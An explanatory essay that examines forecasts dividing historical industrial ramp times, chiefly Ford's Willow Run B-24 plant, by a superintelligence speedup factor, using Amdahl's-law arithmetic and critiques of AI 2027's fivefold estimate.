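# Dividing Historical Industrial Ramp Times by a Superintelligence Speedup Factor

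## How a scenario speeds up a past production ramp

Some forecasts of the economy after advanced AI include a rapid build-up of robots, in which factories switch to making robots, the robots help build more factories, and output climbs for years. No such build-up has happened yet, so forecasters start from the closest historical precedent, often the American war effort of the 1940s, when car makers refitted their plants to produce aircraft and tanks. They divide the time that effort took by a speedup factor that represents the better planning of a superintelligence, an AI system much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. For example, if the historical ramp took three years and the speedup factor is five, the forecast ramp takes 7.2 months.

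A production ramp is the period from the decision to make a product in quantity until the factory reaches its intended rate of output. A forecaster starts with the length of a historical ramp, called the baseline ramp, and divides it by a speedup multiplier. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of AI development up to and beyond superintelligence, uses a multiplier of about five. For the baseline, Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* cites Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, which reached a rate of one bomber an hour three years after the government's request.

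Dividing the whole ramp time by one speedup factor speeds up every part of the ramp equally. In a real ramp, some work is mostly thinking and some is mostly waiting for steel, concrete and machines, so one factor is unlikely to fit both.

### The steps of a ramp

Product design settles what the factory will make, and production planning settles the order of operations, the floor layout, the machines and the number of workers. Procurement then orders the machines, parts and materials, each of which has a lead time, the wait between ordering it and receiving it. Some of the longest lead times are for tooling (the dies, jigs, fixtures and machine tools made for producing one product), because toolmakers can finish little of it before the drawings are firm.

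The line also needs a building, either a greenfield factory on an unused site or a conversion, which is an existing factory refitted to make a different product. Engineers then commission the line by installing, testing and adjusting it until it makes acceptable goods, while managers hire and train a workforce. Finally, output climbs from a few units a week to the intended rate as the staff find out what goes wrong in practice.

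Later steps can send engineers back to earlier ones. In car making, according to *From product development to market introduction*, engineers go through a pre-series and a pilot production before series production, and use numerous prototypes to resolve faults in both the product and the process. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) consider the building less important than the production line inside it, which consists of the precision equipment, the process and the workers able to run it.

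Many of these steps run at the same time, so adding up their lengths would overstate the length of the ramp. The critical path, a chain of dependent steps, sets the shortest possible length of a project. *Ten Best Practices*, part of a scheduling guide by the US Government Accountability Office, defines it as "the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities". Steps off that path have float, which is time they can lose without delaying the end. Training is often one of them. Denain and Rivière expect that a robot factory could train most of its workers during the year or so of construction. In that case, a superintelligent tutor that halved the training time would not make the factory open any sooner.

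### The arithmetic of a partial speedup

Suppose the critical path of the baseline ramp has length T. An AI system speeds up a share p of it by a factor of k and leaves the rest as it was. The untouched steps still take (1 − p)T, and the others now take pT/k. Dividing the old length by the new one gives the speedup of the whole:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it for programs in which only part of the work can run on many processors at once. As k grows, p/k shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p), a ceiling that *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies to teams of AI agents whose work still depends on human judgement. A fivefold speedup is therefore impossible if more than a fifth of the critical path is untouched, however large k is. A three-year ramp sped up fivefold would take 7.2 months, so untouched steps that take 7.2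 months would fill the whole new schedule. To reach a fivefold speedup, the rest of the path has to go 17 times faster if 15% is untouched and 9 times faster if 10% is untouched.

In a hypothetical example, a production ramp takes 36 months, all on the critical path. Design and planning take 8 months, and procurement, tooling, construction, commissioning and the climb to full rate take the other 28.

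- If an AI system does the design and planning 20 times faster, those 8 months become 0.4 and the ramp takes 28.4 months. That is 1.27 times faster. Infinitely fast planning would raise the figure only to 1.29.
- If the other 28 months also halve, the ramp takes 14.4 months, which is 2.5 times faster.
- To reach 7.2 months, the other steps have to fit into 6.8 months, so they must go about 4.1 times faster.

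A fivefold speedup would therefore have to come mostly from faster physical steps. The split of 8 and 28 months is arbitrary, and a ramp that spent more of its time on design would gain more from faster thinking alone. But even if planning took half of the 36 months, speeding it up 20-fold would make the whole ramp only 1.9 times faster.

The second and third lines of the example use one factor for planning and another for everything else. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives the general formula. If each step has its own share of the original time, w, and its own speedup, s, the overall speedup is 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …). In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) did this kind of calculation for computer chips, from specification to a qualified device, with hypothetical numbers. In the most optimistic scenario, design is eight times faster and verification four times faster, but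 fabrication and assembly, which take up a fifth of the original time, are only 1.1 times faster. After a small allowance for extra checking, the whole project takes half as long.

The estimate depends on how much faster the physical steps can go, and published guesses vary widely. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) reviewed reports of AI in laboratories and concluded that future systems could speed up cognitive tasks by as much as 100 times and physical ones by as much as 25. With those factors the invented ramp would take 1.2 months. But they are a poor guide to a factory, because they assume robots that already do most of the handling, and the factory in these scenarios is meant to produce those robots. Some of the gains are also in throughput, which does little to make a single building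 go up faster. One automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in eight days because it handled 16 samples at once, and individual experiments may not have finished much sooner. The eight senior researchers consulted for the paper doubted that even laboratory experiments would speed up strongly.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate that AI direction could make human workers about twice as productive, by bringing average workers up to the level of the best. They estimate that it could also make organisations about three times as productive, by running them as the top firms are run. Multiplied together, those gains exceed the 4.1 that the example needs. However, they are gains in output per worker, and they don't shorten fixed waits such as the time concrete takes to cure.

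### Shortening a ramp without speeding up any step

The formula assumes a fixed sequence of steps, but good planners can change the sequence. They can run steps in parallel, order long-lead items early and avoid doing work twice. These changes shorten the ramp even if machines and builders work no faster, so accounting for them would strengthen the forecasters' case.

Suppose that the 28 physical months of the invented ramp consist of 9 months of construction, 9 months of waiting for machine tools that the company orders only once the building is up, 4 months of commissioning and 6 months of climbing to full rate. An AI planner that knows which tools the line will need orders them on the day construction starts. The two waits then overlap, which saves 9 months and, with fast planning, brings the ramp down to 19.4 months. Suppose also that 2 of the commissioning months were spent remaking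 tools that did not fit, and that better drawings prevent this. The ramp then takes 17.4 months, which is 2.1 times faster than the baseline, compared with 1.27 times faster from fast planning alone. To reach 7.2 months, the remaining physical steps would have to go 2.5 times faster, instead of the 4.1 times needed without these changes. Construction and tool delivery would both have to speed up, because they run at the same time and commissioning can't start until the slower one finishes.

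There is some sign of this effect in the laboratory evidence. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe a protein-engineering project with AI in the loop that took six months, including shipping delays, compared with the usual six to twelve. The project's researchers thought better planning could cut this to two months, but they had not done it.

Avoiding rework can save more time than speeding up any single step. A chip design with a fault found only after manufacture has to be fabricated again, which takes 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to a 2021 industry figure that Wang cites. Wang calculates the expected delivery time by adding to the time for a first pass the probability of each possible repeat times the delay it causes. A check that adds two weeks but removes a 30% chance of a 14-week repeat saves 2.2 weeks on average. A planner that seldom makes mistakes could therefore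 finish sooner by taking longer at the start.

Human managers already know these methods and their drawbacks. GAO's *Strategies for Recovery and Acceleration* lists "fast tracking", which overlaps steps normally done in sequence, and "crashing", which adds people or equipment to a step. Overlapping steps can introduce risk and lower quality, since people start work on things that may still change. Crashing costs money and may bring in less experienced labour. A superintelligence might avoid some of these problems, for instance by correctly predicting which parts of a design will stay the same. It would speed up a baseline ramp less if the managers had already overlapped as many steps as they dared, which is likely in a wartime programme with unlimited money and a desperate customer.

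Better design can also remove a step. If engineers find a version of the product that needs no new dies, the wait for dies disappears, which no value of k in the formula describes. Kokotajlo and colleagues make a similar assumption when they have superintelligences design robots that are cheaper to produce than existing ones. The time saved depends on the product, and a bomber's production ramp is little help in estimating it.

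### Delay and growth

*The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions that abundant planners could also be used to do more jobs in the same time, rather than to finish a fixed job sooner, an idea computer scientists call Gustafson's law. A superintelligence that could not open a factory any faster might still open a hundred at once. The first robot would take just as long to arrive, but output afterwards would be far larger.

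"Five times faster" can refer to either the delay or the growth rate. The delay is the fixed wait between the decision and the first output. The growth rate is how fast production expands after that, and forecasters usually state it as a doubling time, the time output or a stock of machines takes to double. In another invented case, a new industry needs 24 months before its first output, and output then doubles every 12 months. The table shows its rate of output 36 months after the decision, as a multiple of its starting rate.

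| What goes five times faster | Delay | Doubling time | Output at month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 months | 12 months | 2 times the starting rate |
| The delay | 4.8 months | 12 months | 6 times |
| The growth | 24 months | 2.4 months | 32 times |
| Both | 4.8 months | 2.4 months | 8,192 times |

Shortening the delay moves the whole curve earlier, which in this case triples production at any later time, whereas a shorter doubling time makes production grow faster, so its effect keeps increasing. A forecaster who applies one multiplier to both is making two claims. Evidence for a shorter delay, such as a factory that opened in record time, does not support the claim about faster growth.

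The main forecasts distinguish converting existing factories from building new capacity. *AI 2027* applies its fivefold factor to the conversion of existing factories and argues separately that the robot economy, once running, would double about every year. Denain and Rivière, who assume ordinary human managers throughout, treat building new factories as a delay during which output cannot rise much above its existing trend. Davidson and Hadshar also distinguish a one-time gain from a doubling time. They estimate that AI direction of human labour would raise physical output about tenfold before reaching the limits of what people can do, after which sustained growth would have to come from robots that build robots.

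The climb to full rate lies between the delay and the growth, and part of it is learning. The learning curve, also called Wright's law, is the fall in cost or labour per unit as the total number of units ever made grows. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* uses a 20% fall for each doubling of that total, a middle value from estimates that range from 5% to 40% across industries.

The learning curve is hard to fit into the formula because it tracks units made, not months. A superintelligence might learn more from each faulty unit than human engineers do, and so need fewer of them, but it can't study faults until the line has made something. Constant improvement can also slow a ramp. Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, modelled a factory whose staff are learning to run a process while its engineers want to change it, and found that it can be best to delay the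 changes even when they cost nothing. An AI system that produced a better process every week would face the same choice, and might reach full rate sooner by postponing most of its improvements.

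## AI 2027 and its fivefold factor

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and *AI 2027*'s lead author, estimated a speedup of about five in January 2025, three months before the scenario came out. He was responding to Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?*, which suggested that converted car factories might make a billion humanoid robots a year within about five years. Kokotajlo compared how fast such a conversion might go with and without a superintelligence in charge.

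### The estimate of January 2025

Kokotajlo first imagined a world without superintelligence in which people pursue humanoid robots as if they were the key to winning a world war. After a quick look at the data, he guessed that combat aircraft production in the Second World War grew tenfold within one to two years and then roughly doubled each year. He assumed robot production would grow about tenfold a year, from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years. The starting figure was realistic, since Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made roughly 16,000 humanoids in 2025.

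The five-year baseline, however, assumes faster growth than the wartime rate Kokotajlo described. Tenfold growth in the first year or two, followed by a doubling every year, multiplies output by 80 to 160 over five years, but going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion requires a factor of 100,000. At the wartime rate that would take 14 or 15 years, which a fivefold speedup would cut to about three. Todd replied that five straight years of tenfold growth was a lot, and that the war economy had not quite managed it. Kokotajlo's assumption may still be reasonable. Ten thousand robots a year would use a tiny part of the car industry's capacity, so growth could stay fast for longer than it did for aircraft. But in that case the five-year baseline rests on a judgement about how much capacity companies could convert, and the wartime growth figures do little to support it.

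Kokotajlo guessed that, with superintelligence directing the work at every level and governments waiving red tape, production would reach a billion robots a year within about a year. One reason was that a superintelligence would need much less on-the-job experience than a human company. It could study two decades of data from firms such as Tesla, Boston Dynamics, Ford and SpaceX, and the blueprints and prototypes of current robots, and gain the same know-how with little practice. This would help most with design and with the climb to full production rate. But none of those companies had mass-produced a humanoid robot, so their records would contain little about the faults that occur on such a production line.

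Kokotajlo also imagined the superintelligence taking a week to write a plan for refitting existing factories. People would carry out the plan in six months, and the factories would then be making about a million robots a year. Almost all of that time is physical work, such as ordering machines, clearing out old lines, and installing and commissioning new ones. He did not break the six months down into steps or explain why the work would not take three months or eighteen.

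As evidence, he compared two rocket companies. SpaceX seemed to him to work about five times faster than Blue Origin, and he inferred that the physical bottlenecks both companies face can't be very tight. He thought a superintelligence should be at least as far above Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, as Musk is above a typical competitor. He considered this very cautious, because Musk is one person with a limited number of employees, while a superintelligence could run many copies of itself at high speed. He didn't regard five as a ceiling, and thought there was no good way to set an upper limit short of speculative nanotechnology.

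Todd replied that another fivefold speedup sounded plausible, but he did not calculate it separately. His doubts were about the starting point. Existing robots might be too clumsy for the tasks that limit further robot production, and people might then need a decade or more to be able to make even 10,000 good enough robots a year. He also suspected that a modern robot factory is a bigger step up from a car factory than an aircraft factory was in the 1940s.

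Kokotajlo answered that software had been the main obstacle, and that engineers had probably already built hands as dexterous as human ones, though only as very expensive prototypes. Cars and robots use similar batteries, chips, motors and sensors, made to similar tolerances. The first useful robots could also be slow, need frequent charging and wear out after a year. A robot that students built from about $30,000 of parts gives some support to his view of software. With a person controlling it remotely, it has made coffee, emptied a dishwasher and folded laundry. But housework is very different from assembling gearboxes all day, and it is little evidence of how long such a machine would last in a factory.

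### The conversion in the scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gave the fivefold figure in a footnote to its appendix on how quickly a robot economy could double. In the appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a faster version of the wartime conversion, with raw materials and transport redirected as well as factories, and the footnote puts it at "about 5x faster". They call this a reasonable guess for a million superintelligences after allowing for bottlenecks, but say they are very uncertain. They don't list the bottlenecks or state which wartime programme they are speeding up or how long it took, so the multiplier has no stated baseline.

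In one of the scenario's two endings, the AI race continues and superintelligence arrives in December 2027. During 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones, where an AI system acts as central planner and the governments waive red tape. High pay attracts workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere, and the AI instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses in every detail of building the factories. By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million robots a month.

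In the other ending, the leading AI company slows down to make its systems safer, yet robot production rises sooner. The company begins buying and converting car factories in February 2028. American factories build about a million cars a month, and Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that converting a tenth of them might yield 100,000 robots a month, one for each car. In their scenario, production is then heading for a million units a month by the middle of the year, counting humanoids, vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment. That ramp takes about five months, which is roughly seven times faster than Willow Run's three years. In a footnote they acknowledge that nobody has converted assembly lines this quickly, and they attribute the pace to superintelligences running the whole process. But in this ending superintelligence arrives only in April, two months after the conversion begins.

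The story suggests where the time would be saved. Workers who get instructions for every part need less training and make fewer mistakes. An AI that tracks every order can warn the factory about a late delivery or find another supplier, which removes waiting caused by poor coordination. It helps less when a machine tool takes eight months to make, unless the toolmaker also speeds up. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the bottleneck as physical, because people still have to buy and assemble equipment and then produce and transport the robots.

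Kokotajlo and colleagues support the pace with another of Musk's projects, one of the world's largest data centres, which Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, credited Musk with building in about a tenth of the usual time. They take this with "a massive grain of salt" and write that they would otherwise have forecast much faster growth. Their caution is justified, because Huang's figure of 19 days runs from the arrival of the first racks of computers to the start of training, while Musk's company xAI gives 122 days for the project. xAI also put the computers in a disused appliance factory in Memphis, so it did not have to wait for a new building.

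To estimate how fast the economy could grow after the conversion, Kokotajlo and colleagues compare a factory's weight with the weight of what it makes. They estimate the weight of Tesla's Shanghai factory from that of the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. At the same weight per square foot, the factory's 4.5 million square feet would weigh about 590,000 tons. The factory makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, so it produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. They suggest that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself as quickly. The comparison leaves out the mines, steelworks, battery plants and toolmakers that supply the factory, which a self-reproducing economy would also have to copy. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the true doubling time could be much shorter than a year, since plants and insects sometimes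 double in weeks.

### Three, four or five times faster

Scott Alexander, a co-author, gives a smaller speedup. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he describes the scenario as assuming that a superintelligence could do in one year what 1940s bureaucrats did in three. The table compares the versions.

| Version | Without superintelligence | With superintelligence | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo in January 2025, whole ramp | From 10,000 to a billion robots a year in 5 years | About 1 year | 5 |
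| Kokotajlo in January 2025, first stage | Tenfold growth in a year | Hundredfold growth in 6 months | 4 |
| *AI 2027*, appendix | Wartime conversion, length not given | Length not given | About 5 |
| Alexander | 3 years | 1 year | 3 |

The speedup factor for the first stage of Kokotajlo's ramp is four, because hundredfold growth takes six months instead of the two years it would take at the human pace. If production kept growing at that faster rate, it would reach a billion units per year after 15 months, which is close to his "about a year". The difference between a factor of three and a factor of five is small for guesses this rough.

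The forecasts of output differ much more. In January 2025, Kokotajlo expected production of a billion robots a year about one year after superintelligence. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, production at that point is 12 million a year, about 80 times lower. Since both use a speedup of about five, the difference must come from other assumptions, such as how many robots a converted car factory can make. The scenario's example assumes one robot per car. Todd compared robots with cars by weight, and his billion robots amount to about 11 for each of the roughly 90 million cars made worldwide each year. One reader objected that a humanoid has many more motors and joints than a car, so comparing by weight probably underestimates the work. Another objection was that some car factories would have to keep making cars. Todd replied that converting half of them would still yield half a billion robots,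 and that he was only estimating to within a factor of ten. At that level of precision, choosing a threefold or fivefold speedup hardly affects the forecast.

Alexander is "skeptical" even of his slower version, but he writes that Kokotajlo and the other forecasters have done careful research and that he can object only on the basis of "vague heuristics".

A more specific objection is that the advantages he credits for Willow Run's speed can't explain why a programme run by superintelligences would be three or five times faster, since the wartime programme had them too. He lists almost unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories. He expects superintelligences to get the same advantages because investors would want a share of the profits, governments would fear falling behind China, and OpenAI was already worth more in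 2025 than all the American car companies except Tesla combined. Waiving red tape can't explain the difference either, to the extent that wartime governments had already done it. Most of the speedup would have to come from better design and management.

Fivefold remained the usual figure after publication. 80,000 Hours (2025), in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, summarised an interview with him as predicting a build-up about five times faster than the American war mobilisation. In the published highlights, Kokotajlo instead draws a comparison with the computing power AI companies use for training. It had been growing about threefold a year in peacetime and under ordinary managers, so he expected a wartime economy under superintelligence to grow substantially faster. The growth in computing power is good evidence that demand and money can produce rapid growth. However, part of it came from better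 chips and from AI companies buying a larger share of existing factories' chip output, and a robot industry might not have equally easy gains.

### SpaceX and Blue Origin

If design and management have to supply most of the speedup, the comparison between SpaceX and Blue Origin becomes the main evidence for it. Musk founded SpaceX in 2002, and it first reached orbit about six and a half years later, in September 2008, with a small rocket called Falcon 1. Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin in 2000, and it first reached orbit more than 24 years later, in January 2025, with a much larger rocket called New Glenn. By that measure, SpaceX was nearly four times as fast.

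Other measures give very different ratios. SpaceX first landed a booster from an orbital launch in December 2015 and Blue Origin did so in November 2025, so SpaceX got from its founding to a landing a little less than twice as fast. The ratio is similar for the time between announcing a rocket and flying it, which was just under five years for SpaceX's Falcon 9 and a little over eight for Blue Origin's New Glenn. The gap in launches is far larger, since SpaceX launched its Falcon rockets more than 130 times in 2024 and Blue Origin had not yet reached orbit. Kokotajlo's figure of five is within this range, but the range is too wide to favor five over two or fifty.

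Money alone doesn't explain the gap. Musk put about $100 million of his own into SpaceX. NASA awarded the company $278 million in 2006 to develop a cargo service and a $1.6 billion contract in 2008 for cargo flights. Bezos largely paid for Blue Origin himself. In 2017 he said he was selling about $1 billion of Amazon shares a year to fund it, and that New Glenn would cost about $2.5 billion to develop. NASA put the development cost of the first Falcon 9 at about $300 million. New Glenn is a bigger and more ambitious rocket, but a shortage of money probably didn't delay it in those later years.

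The comparison therefore supports Kokotajlo's view that management affects how fast companies can build hardware. But the gap is partly due to the companies' different goals. For its first decade Blue Origin was small, worked mainly on short flights to the edge of space, and was in no hurry to reach orbit. SpaceX needed paying customers to survive. A superintelligence might be a better manager than Musk, but wartime factories already had the urgency that Blue Origin lacked.

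SpaceX also learned a lot from physical trials. Its first three Falcon 1 launches failed, and its engineers changed the rocket after each one. Much of its speed came from management's decision to build and fly early, testing more hardware and doing less analysis beforehand. A superintelligence could make the same decision and would probably need fewer failures, though it would still have to build the rockets and fly them.

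Even if SpaceX was five times faster than Blue Origin, it wouldn't follow that a superintelligence could be five times faster than SpaceX. By the formula for a partial speedup, a fivefold gap means that at least 80% of Blue Origin's time was avoidable, but it doesn't show how much of SpaceX's time was. Suppose a slow company takes 20 years to develop a rocket and a fast one takes 4, which is a fivefold gap. If 3 of those 4 years are machining, assembly and engine tests that nobody could shorten, a perfect manager would be only 1.3 times faster than the fast company. If that work takes only 3 months, a perfect manager would be 16 times faster.

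The best companies may still have room to improve. In 2002, an engineer who assumed that no one could do better than the established aerospace companies would have been badly wrong about SpaceX. But SpaceX often misses its own schedules. In 2011 Musk announced Falcon Heavy, which uses three Falcon 9 boosters side by side, and planned to launch it in 2013. The same management that had outpaced Blue Origin didn't launch it until February 2018, nearly seven years after the announcement. Musk later said that combining the boosters had been much harder than it looked. A better planner might have foreseen the difficulty, but would still have had to solve it.

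The wartime baseline is also a poor match for Blue Origin. Forecasters chose the war effort because it was one of the fastest industrial conversions on record, so it already had some of the advantages that SpaceX had over Blue Origin. The threefold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect for organisations has a similar problem, because raising ordinary firms to the level of the top ones would do little for a programme that top managers already ran. To justify applying a multiplier to the best human ramps, a forecaster would need evidence about how much time could have been saved in those ramps.

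### Permits, materials and logistics

A reader asked Kokotajlo in 2026 what would happen if grid connections, power generation, memory chips or chipmaking equipment delayed the build-out for years. Kokotajlo agreed that these are all bottlenecks but said that, as far as he and his colleagues could tell, they aren't severe enough to prevent the growth rates in the scenario. He also argued that progress in robotics is tied to progress in AI research, so AI companies that are close to fully automating their own research are probably also close to having robots that can build and run power plants, chip factories and mines.

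Someone who had spent a lot of time in industrial environments disagreed. The critic argued that even in an extremely aggressive case, factories that build other factories would take years to get running, mainly because of permits, raw materials and logistics. Factory work also involves many problems that only look simple from outside. Folding sheet metal, for example, is basic for a skilled worker but very hard for machine learning. The critic expected that an industrial robotics company founded now would not mature until about 2040.

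Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The critic noted that SpaceX was only now approaching a stock-market listing, although software companies of a similar age had become household names nearly a decade earlier. But companies can choose to stay private, so a listing date is poor evidence of how fast they build. Folding sheet metal is hard for today's systems, whereas the scenario assumes a superintelligence. Permits matter less if a government waives them. Raw materials and logistics are a more serious problem, because opening a mine or shipping a press across an ocean takes time that a government can't waive.

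Kokotajlo's reply depends on how long these waits are, and he did not give figures. For a three-year ramp, a 12-month wait that nobody could shorten would limit the speedup to three, the factor in Alexander's version. An 18-month wait would limit it to two. A planner could avoid some of the waiting by ordering materials early or building with whatever is already available, but a factor of five allows only about seven months of unavoidable waiting.

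Experience with earlier robots is another reason to expect delays. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra discuss when AI could sustain itself without people. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not be able to within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years, partly because the self-driving cars and delivery robots he has reported on have always progressed more slowly than people expected. His dates are not directly comparable with those in *AI 2027*, because self-sustaining AI is a much more demanding goal than a million robots a month. Many of the delays to self-driving cars also came from software that could not handle unusual situations. A superintelligence would presumably be good at that, so these delays support Lee's argument less than manufacturing delays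 would.

### AI 2040: Plan A

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published its next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It is a recommendation to governments, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the meantime, they use AI systems at about the level of the best human experts. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with Kokotajlo, growth still reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33, and countries agree to limit it to one doubling a year by capping and trading computing power. At 85% a year, the economy would double about every 13 or 14 months.

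According to a footnote in the scenario, world output grows roughly 200-fold over the 2030s, equivalent to doubling about every 16 months, and would grow faster without negotiated limits on AI progress and robot production. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing but is not listed as a co-author this time, describes the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). As in *AI 2027*, growth is fastest in special economic zones, but here the countries involved closely monitor one another's zones.

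These accounts give no multiplier for the conversion of factories, and they neither repeat nor withdraw the figure of five. A multiplier can't be calculated from the growth rates either, since the fivefold factor shortened the delay before the first large output. An agreement between governments also holds the growth down, so the rates don't show how fast the authors think factories could convert without limits. The original factor was also for a million superintelligences, which do not exist in the new scenario until 2040. An admirer of the plan wrote in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* that they wished the authors had explained their robotics automation forecasts in more detail.

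Still, the growth rates do not suggest that the authors have become more worried about physical bottlenecks. In *AI 2027*, a robot economy run by superintelligences would double in about a year without outside trade. In *AI 2040*, the whole world economy grows almost as fast in the early 2030s, even though weaker AI systems run it and there are limits on how many robots anyone may build.

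## Willow Run and the American war conversion

The Ford Motor Company built Willow Run, the bomber plant that Alexander uses as a baseline, near Ypsilanti, Michigan, west of Detroit. The plant made the B-24 Liberator, a four-engined bomber designed by Consolidated Aircraft. Willow Run was a greenfield factory, although forecasters cite it as an example of wartime conversion. Ford could bring managers and methods from its car plants, but it had to construct a new building and install new tooling.

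### From the government's request to a bomber an hour

The Army Air Corps sent Ford letters of intent for B-24 production on 21 February 1941, according to *Chronology*, a list of dates in a University of Chicago Press book. By March 1944 the plant was completing a bomber every 63 minutes. The ramp therefore took about 37 months, which agrees with Alexander's three years. *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an account from The Henry Ford museum, puts the peak a month later, when workers on two nine-hour shifts finished 453 aircraft in 468 hours.

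| Period | Length | Work under way |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February to 18 April 1941 | 2 months | Planning, until Ford broke ground |
| April to September 1941 | 5 months | Construction, until Ford made the first parts |
| September 1941 to 10 September 1942 | 12 months | Parts production, tooling and hiring, until the first complete bomber |
| September 1942 to March 1944 | 18 months | Climb to one bomber every 63 minutes |

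A fuller version of *Willow Run Bomber Plant* gives the date of the first parts. Ford was making parts a year before it completed a bomber, so construction, tooling and early production overlapped. *Chronology* does not date the tool deliveries, so the 17 months between breaking ground and the first bomber cannot be divided into time for the building and for the tools.

About half of the ramp came after the first bomber. William Knudsen had left the presidency of General Motors to help run the government's production drive. According to the USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*, he knew it would take 18 months to get the tools in place and another 18 to reach peak production. If this later retelling is accurate, Ford took almost exactly as long as an experienced manager thought normal.

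Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, wrote in his memoirs that he sketched the floor plan in one night on hotel notepaper, after watching Consolidated's workers in San Diego. In the same passage, which the consultancy Strategos reproduces, he says the plant took two years to build and met its schedule. But in August 1943 the Army's air staff confronted Ford over its repeated failures to meet the schedule. If the sketch did take one night, a superintelligence could have saved Ford at most one night on the floor plan.

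The detailed engineering took much more work. Drawings existed for only about 80% of the aircraft, and some contradicted one another, because Consolidated relied on skilled workers to fill in the gaps. Ford turned about 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000 that inexperienced workers could follow. Sorensen's team also divided the bomber into 11 major assemblies and 69 subassemblies, which they used to plan the order of production. An AI system could probably do such work far faster than Ford's engineers. Some of the work overlapped with construction, so the ramp would have shortened by less than the time saved, but toolmakers could have started earlier on parts whose drawings were ready.

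Ford's target also rose. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, describes a first plan for 100 "knock-down" kits a month, which other companies would assemble at Tulsa and Fort Worth. During 1941 the government tripled the planned size of the plant and asked for 150 kits and 200 complete bombers a month. Ford made 453 aircraft in April 1944, more than the new target, so it reached the rate planned in 1941 somewhat before the end of the 37 months.

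The 37 months leave out the design of the bomber. Consolidated started designing the B-24 in September 1938 and flew a prototype in December 1939. Willow Run reached a bomber an hour five and a half years after design began. A forecaster who uses the three-year baseline for robots therefore assumes that a good robot design already exists, and can't also count time saved by designing the robot faster.

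### Workers, housing and design changes

Five months after the first bomber, output was still tiny. The Evening Post's *Plane Production at New U.S. Plants* (1943) reported that Harry Truman, who chaired a Senate committee on the defence programme, said in February 1943 that there was "virtually no production" at Willow Run. The Office of War Information thought the plant might reach its peak within a year, which was nearly right. The Northern Advocate's *Delay In Willow Run Production* (1943) reported that Edsel Ford, the company's president, told the senators to expect 20 bombers a day before the end of 1943. In April 1944 the plant still averaged only about 17 a day.

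Members of Truman's committee blamed a shortage of workers and changes in the bomber's design. More than 10,000 employees had left since the summer of 1942, half of them for the armed forces. The workforce had still grown from about 22,000 in June 1942 to 30,000 or 37,000 in February, depending on the source. On these figures, Ford hired roughly 1,700 to 2,300 people for every 1,000 it added to its workforce. This was similar to the aircraft industry as a whole, which hired 2,100 for every 1,000 it added in 1942.

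Ford's site made recruitment harder because it had little housing nearby. President Roosevelt approved a study of a new town for the workers in November 1941, seven months after Ford broke ground. In May 1942 the National Housing Agency announced a permanent community of 6,000 homes. By the end of August the War Production Board, which controlled the war economy, had cut the plan to 2,500. State police had also evicted workers camping near the plant by then. The first dormitories opened in February 1943 and the first family apartments in August, almost a year after the first bomber. The family housing never held more than 1,728 families, while the plant employed more than 42,000 people at its peak.

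A better planner would have started building housing at the same time as the factory, or sent more of the work to places where workers already lived. In April 1943 Ford agreed to the second remedy and began moving some B-24 work to other manufacturers. Employment fell by a third between June 1943 and June 1944, partly because subcontractors had taken over some of the work and each bomber needed fewer hours of labour. Production still peaked during that period.

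It is less clear that better planning could have prevented the trouble with design changes. Ford's methods depended on a fixed design, and according to The Henry Ford, each change required slow and expensive updates to the assembly line. Strategos counts ten model changes and thousands of smaller ones. Ford also used hard steel dies, where aircraft makers preferred softer metal. The steel dies were more precise and lasted longer, but they suited a product that stayed the same. Ford could have begun with soft dies and ordered steel ones once the design settled, but it would have had to make some tools twice.

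However, the design kept changing as pilots learned in combat what they needed. A superintelligence could have caught many faults in the drawings and predicted some of the pilots' requests, but nobody in early 1941 could have known everything that crews would need in deserts, over the Arctic or against submarines.

The Army eventually moved most of the changes out of the factories. Factories built a standard model, and modification centres then altered each aircraft for its destination. The first centre opened in January 1942, and twelve were working by July. *The Production Record*, the next chapter of the official history, concludes that before 1944 the Army could not have reduced this modification work much without unacceptable delays in production. But the centres employed more than 45,000 people at their peak, and in one case workers spent 8,000 hours altering an aircraft that had taken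 9,000 hours to build. A factory's output rate can therefore overstate how many usable aircraft it delivered.

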